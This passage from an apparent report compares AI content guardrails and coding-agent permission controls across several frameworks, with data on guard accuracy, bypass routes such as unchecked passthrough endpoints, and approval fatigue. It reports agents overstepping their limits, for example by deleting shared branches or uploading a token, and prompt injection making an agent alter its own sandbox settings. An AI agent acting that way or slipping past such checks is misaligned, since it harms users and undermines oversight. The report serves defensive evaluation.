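| OGX | No, because the script doesn't name the shield | Any application developer | In the requests themselves, by looking for the missing name |
| LiteLLM, check attached to all requests | Yes | The administrator, a caller with permission to change checks, or anyone using an unchecked pass-through endpoint | In a header on each response that lists the checks that ran |
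| NVIDIA | Yes, if the script uses the guarded virtual model | The administrator, or a caller who can use another route to the same model | In the administrator's list of virtual models, in part |
| Red Hat | Yes, if the script uses the checking server and its default set | The administrator, a caller who picks a lenient set, or a developer who calls the model separately | In the checking server's traces, if the administrator has turned tracing on |

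In OGX, the card number can get through without anyone making a mistake. The script receives an ordinary summary, so the developer has no reason to suspect that a check is missing. LiteLLM protects developers without their knowing it. Its response header would also reveal a missing check, but only if somebody reads it, and a script that uses only the summary will ignore the header.

An administrator can't tell from NVIDIA's list of virtual models alone whether every request is checked. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Studio Virtual Models*, the screen that shows the list is a preview feature and is off by default. When turned on, it shows how many processing steps each virtual model has but hides the passthrough routes that the platform creates automatically. A request would most likely reach the model unchecked on those routes. A virtual model that uses the "default" set would also appear with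 a processing step, even though that step checks nothing. The administrator has to open the details to see which set the virtual model uses.

Counting the checks also misses requests that never reach the checker. Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, the documentation of the community project behind OpenShift AI, lists the statistics that an older checking service keeps: how many requests each check handled, how many it flagged and how many failed with an error. To count the missing requests, the administrator would have to compare these statistics with the inference server's own count. If the model answered 10,000 requests and the checker handled 9,200, then 800 bypassed the checker.

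That older service can also have an unchecked route by design. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails*, which now marks the service as legacy, includes a sample configuration with a route named "passthrough" that has no checks. Anyone who copies the sample creates both a guarded and an unguarded address on the same server.

A script that can connect directly to the inference server bypasses the shield, the gateway and the virtual model, just as it would bypass any separate guard model. Anyone who gets past the access safeguard around the model can therefore avoid these content safeguards too.

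### Hosted platforms

Large hosted platforms place their checks in similar places but differ in how far customers can relax them. The terms below are as of 2025, and all three companies revise them often.

Google's Gemini API let developers set blocking thresholds in each request, without approval, for each of several categories, including harassment and dangerous content. For Google's newer models at the time, these adjustable filters were off by default. Developers could not turn off Google's separate protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children.

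Amazon Bedrock resembled OGX. Its configurable guardrails did nothing until a customer created one and named it in a request, and the customer could leave it out without Amazon's approval. During 2025 Amazon added a way for the customer's administrator to reject any request that didn't name a required guardrail. This prevents the kind of omission that let the nightly script's card number through in OGX, and application developers can still add their own checks.

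Microsoft's Azure OpenAI was the strictest of the three. By default, each model deployment had a filter that blocked prompts and answers it rated as medium severity or worse for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Customers could adjust the threshold themselves, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. Deployers of OGX and LiteLLM can remove a check by editing a configuration file, without getting the maintainers' approval or telling anyone.

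## What does a content safeguard cost, and what does it catch?

A deployer who adds a guard model to a self-hosted system has to run a second model, wait for its verdicts and accept its mistakes. The amount of protection this gives depends on the guard they choose, the text they give it and how common harmful requests are in their traffic.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models are language models that a developer has trained further to classify text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the prompt for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which contains an instruction to classify, a list of unsafe categories with definitions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and attempts to override the system prompt, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 has fourteen. In *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*,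 vLLM's recipe for running the guard, the sample verdict is two lines, "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent".

The label comes from a probability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, calculate it from the guard's scores for the two possible verdicts. If *u* is the score for "unsafe" and *s* the score for "safe", the probability of harm is

*p* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*)),

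and the system flags the text when *p* exceeds a threshold. An application that reads only the printed label is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. A lower one catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

Qwen3Guard has a simpler adjustment, a third label called "controversial". A deployer can treat text with this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To create the label, the Qwen Team trained some models to be stricter than others and labeled the examples on which the models disagreed as controversial.

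The right mode depends on how strictly the deployer defines "unsafe". Test results usually come as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful text that the guard flags) with precision (the share of flags that are right). On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, but that figure uses the better mode for each set. Either mode on its own averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard.

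Some guards accept a policy the deployer writes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes one with 4 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is another. *TRACE* (2026) lists it as GPTSafeGuard, with 20 billion parameters, and reports that it also explains its verdicts.

A deployer can check prompts, answers or both. A prompt check can save the main model's computing time, but many alarming prompts would have received a harmless answer anyway. An answer check examines the text the user would see, but the main model has to write that text first. Guards also tend to do worse on answers than on prompts. *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 63.6% of harmful requests and 52.5% of harmful answers in its tests.

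### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most guard models classify only finished answers, so a deployer who wants to check an answer before the user starts reading it cannot stream it. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer.

The deployer could instead check the answer at intervals as it is generated. The Qwen Team simulated this by sending the guard all the text so far after every 32 tokens. A 512-token answer then needs 16 checks. Unless the server can reuse work from earlier checks, the guard has to process 4,352 tokens in total, 8.5 times the length of the answer.

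Their alternative is a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token as the main model produces it, without reprocessing the earlier ones. Training it required knowing where an unsafe answer becomes unsafe. The team cut such answers off at each token and had several models continue them. They marked the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe.

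The streaming guard flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row, to avoid false alarms. In about 86% of 813 test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The streaming version scores roughly two points lower than the ordinary one. Users may also see the start of an unsafe sentence before the application cuts it off.

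### Memory

Models commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes, so a guard with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of graphics memory just to hold its parameters. It also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and more when it handles several requests at once.

In the OGX tutorial from fips-agents, the safeguard needs a larger graphics card than the model it protects. The safeguard is a version of Llama Guard 4 that Red Hat has compressed to about 1 byte per parameter. Its 12 billion parameters should take up about 12 GB, but the model uses 16.5 GB once loaded, partly because it can also read images. On a 24 GB card, it then fails when vLLM tries to reserve about 5 GB more, so the tutorial calls for a second card with at least 48 GB. The protected model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, fits in 16 GB because it stores its parameters more compactly.

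*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a much smaller guard, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its parameters take up 1.11 GiB of memory, and it uses at most 1.92 GiB when checking a text of 2,048 tokens. A guard of that size can often share a card with the main model.

### Accuracy and delay

The same paper has the most useful recent comparison because it evaluated fifteen guards using the same test and timing rules. The table gives its results for the current guards. The request columns cover plainly worded requests, and the delay is the median time for one check.

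| Guard | Parameters | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 74% | 153 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 91% | 4% | 67% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 86% | 7% | 61% | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62% | 7% | 31% | 86 ms |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 90% | 9% | 52% | 55 ms |
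| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 95% | 2% | 84% | 14 ms |

The last row deserves some suspicion because Oblakov and colleagues work for HiveTraceLab, which makes that guard, and these accuracy figures come from a Russian test set that the company wrote and used during development. The guard flagged 40 of 71 harmless answers in a separate set that the team held back until the model was final. The column on answers is weak evidence for every guard because it rests on 61 harmful answers, which the guards received without the questions that prompted them.

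The comparison leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, which is probably slower than the guards in the table because it writes out its reasoning and each extra token takes time. Shorter reasoning might reduce the delay. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guards on explanations of different lengths. A guard that wrote one sentence, about 15 tokens, and one that wrote about 300 tokens both averaged an F1 of 0.841 on standard safety tests. On custom policies, the longer reasoning did better, at 0.878 against 0.854. Deployers of an earlier NVIDIA guard can turn reasoning off for speed or on for complex policies of their own, according to the company's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*.

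A chat user would hardly notice a delay of 150 milliseconds. But for an agent that makes 40 model calls, a check before and after each call would add about 12 seconds. The delay also depends heavily on the set-up. HiveTraceLab's own guard took 33 milliseconds instead of 14 when the team served it with different settings. Those timings covered one request at a time, so they don't show how long a check takes on a busy server.

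Other tests rank the guards differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) set each guard's threshold to allow at most 10% false alarms. On one group of tasks, Llama Guard 4 then caught 83% of the misuse and Qwen3Guard 69%, the reverse of HiveTraceLab's order. On prompt injection, they caught only 49% and 24% respectively. When the researchers replaced Meta's list of forbidden content with their own, Llama Guard 4 caught 89% of the misuse in the first group. Some of the errors a test records are therefore disagreements about policy, and a deployer can learn more from trying a guard on a few hundred of their own users' requests than from a published ranking. People who try to evade a guard can often find wording that it misses, so these figures overstate the protection against them.

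### What happens in a million requests

Assume a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its guard has 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. Of the 10,000 harmful requests, the guard blocks 9,000 and misses 1,000. It also blocks 2% of the 990,000 harmless requests, which is 19,800. Only 9,000 (about 31%) of its 28,800 blocks are correct.

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

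*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

When *h* is small, the false alarm rate matters far more than recall. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the share of blocks that are correct only to about 34%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase it to 48%. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, 4% of blocks would be correct at the example's original rates.

The next table keeps the assumption that 1% of requests are harmful and compares the assumed rates with HiveTraceLab's measurements.

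| Rates | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 9,200 | 29,700 | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 8,600 | 69,300 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6,200 | 69,300 | 8% |

The assumed rates look generous by other measurements too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four older guards, and none came close to matching both rates. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. Lee and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in which about 7% of the prompts are harmful. It caught roughly half of the harmful prompts, and 47% of its flags were correct, compared with about 77% under the assumed rates.

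A company with ordinary traffic, such as staff questions about spreadsheets, could see fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because many of these tests include harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. HiveTraceLab's guard wrongly flagged 5.3% of the harmless requests that were paired with harmful ones on the same topic, but only 1.6% of all the plainly worded harmless requests in the set.

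A deployer could have a person review the requests that the guard flags instead of blocking them all, but at one minute each, the 28,800 in the example would take 480 hours.

### Harm that the model would have refused anyway

The calculation can overstate a guard's benefit because it counts every harmful request the guard catches, including those the model would have declined anyway. Most released chat models already decline many such requests, and a guard adds protection only where the model would have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 held-out harmful requests that the model had answered, compared with an average recall of 30% over 24 other benchmarks. A guard with high recall on a public test could therefore still add little protection to a well-trained model. It should add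 more where someone has removed the model's refusals, since the guard is trained separately.

The researchers then trained the guard further on harmful requests of the kind it had missed. Its recall on the 105 requests rose to 99%, but the share of harmless prompts with indirect wording that it flagged rose from 0.5% to 38%. When they added harmless examples to the training and used a technique that kept the guard closer to its original behaviour, that share fell below 1%, with recall at 90%. The guard still flagged 13% of the prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, compared with under 2% before the extra training.

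### Protection against usefulness

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable, since reducing the harm that gets through means blocking more useful content or slowing the system down. They tested commercial filters, open guard models and general chatbots acting as moderators on five sets of attacks and five sets of legitimate prompts. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested.

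Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but only 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful prompts, evidently because it let nearly everything through. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step before each verdict, scored 0.986 on SAGE but 0.857 on PHTest, and took about eight seconds per check.

The claim holds for a single guard, where moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. It is weaker when a deployer is choosing between products. Enkrypt AI's filter scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten sets and was also faster, so a deployer who switched from Guardrails AI to Enkrypt AI would gain on every measure in the study. Some of that lead may come from the choice of tests, but nothing in the results suggests that a bad guard must be good at something else. A deployer faces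 the trade-off only after ruling out the guards that are worse in every respect.

### When retrieved documents change the verdict

Many applications look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guard receives the combined text, harmless documents can change its classification.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, giving each guard every request alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the others were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models with a moderation prompt. On average, the added passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. The passages changed 24% of its verdicts,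 about nine in ten of them for the worse, so it missed roughly 19 more requests in every hundred.

When the guards checked answers, 8.4% of their verdicts changed. The answers had no labels, so the researchers examined 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% had made a correct verdict wrong. Adding a single document was enough to cause most of the effect. Telling the guards about the added context, or having the gpt-oss models reason for longer, helped only slightly.

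A deployer can avoid the problem by sending the guard only the user's question, but then the guard can't flag any prompt injection in the retrieved documents. Checking the question and the documents separately would probably avoid most of the interference, but would require more checks per request.

### Smaller guards and routing

A small guard avoids much of the overhead, if it is good enough. The Qwen Team reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 88.1 on English prompts, against 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version, again using the better mode for each test. In HiveTraceLab's run, the small version took a quarter as long as the large one. But at the rates in the earlier table, it blocks more than twice as many harmless requests.

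Another approach is to use a large guard only for difficult cases. SafeRoute, built by Lee and colleagues, runs every request through the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. A small router network uses that guard's internal state to estimate whether it is about to make a mistake that the 8-billion-parameter version would avoid, and if so, sends the request to the larger guard. Over six test sets, the router sent about 20% of the items to the larger guard. The combination averaged an F1 of about 0.75, the same as the large guard alone, compared with 0.67 for the small guard. It took about half the large guard's running time.

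Better routing could improve results further. On one of the six sets, a perfect router would have sent only 5% of the items to the large guard and raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.81, because the small guard is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Routing saves computing time but not memory, since both guards have to stay loaded. It suits a busy service that already has room for a large guard. Someone with a single graphics card will usually be better off with a small guard alone.

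## What may an agent do by default, and do users keep the limits?

An agent that can run commands and edit files can do damage without writing anything a guard model would flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such incidents with its coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

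### Four controls

The most familiar control is approval, where the framework shows the user a command and waits for an answer before running it. This can stop anything the user recognises as harmful, but a single line of code may not reveal much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

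The script could also change between the approval and the run. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that carries out tasks on its owner's machine, tries to guard against this. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that an approval covers one exact command in one folder and, where possible, the contents of the script. If the script changes before it runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it.

A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenClaw's standard container sandbox has no network connection, so an agent inside it couldn't have deleted branches from a shared server. The agent could still ruin any project files the deployer had let it edit. Each extra folder, credential or network connection makes the sandbox more useful but also increases the damage an agent can do.

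An agent with a list of permitted tools can use only the tools on that list. For example, a customer service agent that can only look up orders can't delete one. The list does little if it includes a very general tool, since an agent allowed to run Python can in effect do anything a Python program can do. OpenClaw's deployers can narrow such an entry, for instance to one named script.

The fourth control is a warning in the name of a flag that turns other controls off, meant to make the user think first. The flags that remove all approval prompts in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, both begin with "dangerously". LangChain puts "dangerous" in the names of some settings, including one that permits a file format that can hide code. Such a name prevents accidents and makes the choice easy to find when a colleague searches the company's scripts. But once someone has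 saved the flag in a shortcut, they no longer see the warning. Some products also have a friendlier name for the same behaviour. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists a "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

### Defaults and locks in seven frameworks

LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI are libraries developers use to build their own agents, while the other frameworks in the table are finished programs. Claude Code isn't open source, but Anthropic has published more data than anyone else on how people use its controls. The rows for OpenClaw and Claude Code are current as of autumn 2026, and the other rows as of early 2026. All of these projects change their defaults often.

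| Framework | Approval before an action | Sandbox | Can an organisation lock the settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | None, unless the developer adds it for chosen tools | None | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | None, unless the developer marks a tool as needing it | None | No |
| CrewAI | None; the developer can have a person review a task's result | Code execution is off, and uses a container when on | No |
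| OpenHands, web application | None | On: a container | No |
| Codex, command line | When an action needs to go beyond the sandbox | On: edits only in the project folder, no network | Yes, administrators can restrict the available modes |
| OpenClaw | None | Off | Partly |
| Claude Code | A classifier decides, on most individual and team plans | Off | Yes, for the main settings |

With the three libraries, an agent starts with almost no tools, and the developer decides which to add. Each added tool runs without approval unless the developer requires it. The application's users can't change this unless the developer gives them a setting for it. An organisation can't stop its own developers from changing the settings, because the settings are part of the code they write. It has to restrict the agents from outside the library, by running them in containers or giving them credentials with few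 permissions.

OpenClaw gives organisations more control over these limits. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, the full-access mode requires administrator rights, which an organisation that runs the program centrally can withhold from staff. A stricter policy on the machine where commands run also overrides a looser one in OpenClaw's configuration, except in certain full-access sessions. These controls don't restrain an employee who installs OpenClaw on their own laptop, because they are the administrator there.

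Claude Code's administrators can set a default mode for everyone, disable the automatic mode and add rules against particular actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users can override a default in a settings file with a flag at start-up, so an organisation that wants to prevent running without checks must also disable the mode that allows it. The program also ignores a project's own settings file if it would turn on the automatic mode. Otherwise, anyone who published a code project could loosen the permissions of everyone who downloaded it.

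### What people do with approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required users to approve each command, except harmless ones such as reading a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

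The increase may overstate the effect of experience. A user must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 before Anthropic published the figures in February, and such heavy users may have been more willing to drop the prompts from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That explanation is plausible for how people supervise the quality of the work, but less so for how they supervise safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

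By summer 2026, many users had turned off the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The word "dangerously" in one option's name evidently hasn't deterred many users, although they can also choose the mode through a setting with a milder name. Some of those sessions probably ran inside containers, where skipping the prompts is much less risky.

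Users who saw prompts approved 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read the prompts, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

A controlled experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

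The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites older research that also fits, in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings. But the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest from the start. The testers also approved about five in six dangerous commands early on, before the session could have worn them down. Some may already have been in the habit of approving without reading, and others may not have understood the commands. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed their own files. Anthropic sells the product with the classifier, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the study with people working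 on their own projects.

Reports from real use support both explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved a failure at the approval stage. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear, so at least six involved both. Fewer prompts would help with automatic approval but not with unclear prompts.

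### Is a sandbox the better default?

A sandbox can make most approval prompts unnecessary, because the framework can run a command without asking if the command can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The remaining prompts would concern actions outside the sandbox, where human attention matters most.

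Sandboxing has two main drawbacks. Anthropic describes it as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from doing the wrong thing with files it may edit. Several people in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than asked without leaving the permitted folder. Version control or backups can undo much of that damage, provided the agent can't delete them.

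Anthropic chose a classifier instead. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which the program allows harmless actions, such as reading files and editing the project, and sends the rest to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read, so the agent's arguments and the text of a hostile web page can't sway the decision. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then checks anything flagged again with written reasoning. In a test on 10,000 commands from Anthropic's staff, the first check flagged 8.5% of harmless commands, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%.

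The same test included 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

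Observations of real sessions favour auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all of this resistance came from the models, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no permission checks. Review made a larger difference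 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Someone who runs an agent on a small open-weight model can't count on the model to resist attacks, and so has more to gain from a sandbox or a reviewer.

For coding agents, the evidence favours Codex's arrangement, which sandboxes the agent by default and checks any action that needs to leave the sandbox. A classifier or a person can do the check, and a person will do it better with 16 prompts than with 100. The case is weaker for a personal assistant. Its job is to read its owner's email and send messages, so it can do harm through channels that its sandbox has to leave open.

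### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an assistant of this kind. Its owner sends it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service, and it carries them out on the owner's computer. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project. According to Willison (2026), the first code dates from 25 November 2025, and less than three months later the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

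The early program's gateway, the component that controls the agent, accepted connections only from the same machine by default, but a stranger could still reach the agent by sending it a chat message. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes for a January version, says that a bot whose owner hadn't listed permitted senders could be open to anyone, especially on Telegram, where people can search for bots. From that version on, a new sender needed the owner's approval. The maintainers marked the change as urgent and told owners how to restore the old behaviour.

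OpenClaw (2026) also removed the gateway's no-authentication mode in version 2026.1.29. The gateway now requires a token or password unless the owner connects through Tailscale, a private-network service that verifies identity itself. When a web proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, requests from the internet arrive from a local address, so the gateway could mistake a stranger for the owner. Since the same release, it has treated these connections as remote unless the owner has told it to trust the proxy.

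That release also fixed a serious flaw. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a malicious website could steal a user's token and take full control of the gateway after a single click. In the post announcing the new name, OpenClaw's founder said that security was the top priority and that the project had outgrown what he could maintain alone. Version 2026.2.1, released a few days later, added a safety prompt to the agent's instructions.

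Meanwhile, the number of gateways visible from the internet grew quickly:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January, by searching for web pages with the project's earlier names in their titles.
- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
- Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, relayed a count by the security company SecurityScorecard in mid-February.
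- *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, of which over 15,000 were open to takeover through known flaws.

These counts used different methods, so they don't measure growth precisely. A visible gateway also doesn't necessarily let strangers in. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* notes that most gateways in the Censys count still required a token.

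The sources disagree about why so many OpenClaw instances were visible. BeyondMachines' *Massive exposure of OpenClaw AI agents leaves 40000 instances vulnerable* blames a default that opened the gateway to every network connection, but Censys describes the default as local-only. *ASTELD* more convincingly attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud installations and deliberate choice. BeyondMachines' own figure that 45% of the instances ran on Alibaba Cloud also suggests rented servers rather than home computers. There is similar confusion over Ollama's container image.

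The maintainers kept tightening control over who could reach the agent while loosening control over what it could do. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a gateway that still listens only locally by default and refuses to open to other addresses without authentication. In April, OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.4.2, which made "YOLO mode" the default for commands on the owner's machine, so they run without approval prompts. The release notes list this as an ordinary change, although they have a separate section for changes that might disrupt existing users.

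At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) began to block plugins when a scan found dangerous code, unless the user passed a flag with both "dangerously" and "unsafe" in its name. OpenClaw's current *Tool and agent permissions* states that this built-in blocking no longer runs and lists the flag as deprecated. Users now get a warning before installing a plugin from an unfamiliar source, and deployers can supply their own checking program. The agent can also send messages from one chat service to another by default, and existing users get this default when they upgrade unless they have set the option themselves.

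The maintainers defend the lack of prompts in their security documentation as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that OpenClaw has a single trusted owner. Prompts would add little if only the owner could influence the agent, but the agent also reads emails and web pages written by other people, and a token on the gateway does not block instructions hidden in them. Before version 2026.4.20, such instructions could have led an agent with access to the owner's controls to change its own sandbox and authentication settings, according to *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. The maintainers first blocked those changes and have since stopped the agent's configuration tool from writing any settings directly.

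OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an alternative to YOLO mode, an automatic mode that runs commands on a permitted list at once and has a reviewer model examine the rest. The reviewer can allow a single low-risk command, and it passes anything doubtful to a person. Deployers can run the agent on a local model and use a stronger model as the reviewer. The maintainers say that they may make this mode the default for more users if it proves useful, but that they want to protect people without removing the operator's choice. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends the automatic mode for coding agents, but a new installation still runs commands with no prompts and no sandbox.

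## How many deployers change the settings they are given?

Developers who build on inference software usually set a few options and leave the rest alone. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,398 public GitHub projects that use Transformers, vLLM or OpenAI's programming interface. Developers had set 327 of the three's 331 documented options at least once, but 78.9% of the options appeared in no more than a tenth of the projects using the software they belong to. vLLM has 177 options, and a typical project sets four at a time.

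The researchers collected the projects in September 2026 and kept those with at least 50 stars and some activity since the start of 2025. They then used a program to search the Python code for options that a developer had named and given a value. A check of 163 configurations by hand showed that the program had reported no options that weren't there and had missed about 1%, so the counts are reliable for the code it read.

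The options that developers set most often are mostly ones they need to get a job done. Over 90% of the vLLM projects set at least one option for the length of answers, and 83% set at least one for performance, such as how many graphics chips share the model. Projects that handle images or video were 31 percentage points more likely than other vLLM projects to limit the number of such files in a prompt. Among projects that use OpenAI's interface, those for agents were 14 percentage points more likely than the rest to specify which tools the model may call.

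Developers who set an option may not have changed it, because Zine and colleagues count any value written in the code, even one that equals the default. For example, one option in OpenAI's interface restricts the model to its more probable tokens, but 40% of its recorded values were 1, the default, which restricts nothing. An option may also be rarely set because the default suits nearly everybody or because only a few projects need the function, rather than because developers neglect it.

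The study has large gaps on safety settings. It leaves out the option that lets vLLM and Transformers run program code shipped with a model, because the researchers class it as a technical setting that doesn't affect the output. Neither program runs such code by default, and a count of the developers who turn the option on would have been valuable. The study also leaves out vLLM's network address and API key, because they belong to the web server and the researchers looked at the options for the engine and for choosing tokens. Deployers generally set them in a start command, a container file or an environment variable, and the study largely misses all three.

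The study covers a few options for safety and moderation, including a label that helps OpenAI trace abuse to one of a developer's own users. Developers had used each of these at least once, though possibly in only one project among thousands. The only vLLM option that nobody had set was the chat template, which can contain a safety prompt. Developers may be keeping the publisher's template, but deployers can also supply one in the start command, where the study would not have detected it.

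### Tools with and without a sign-in

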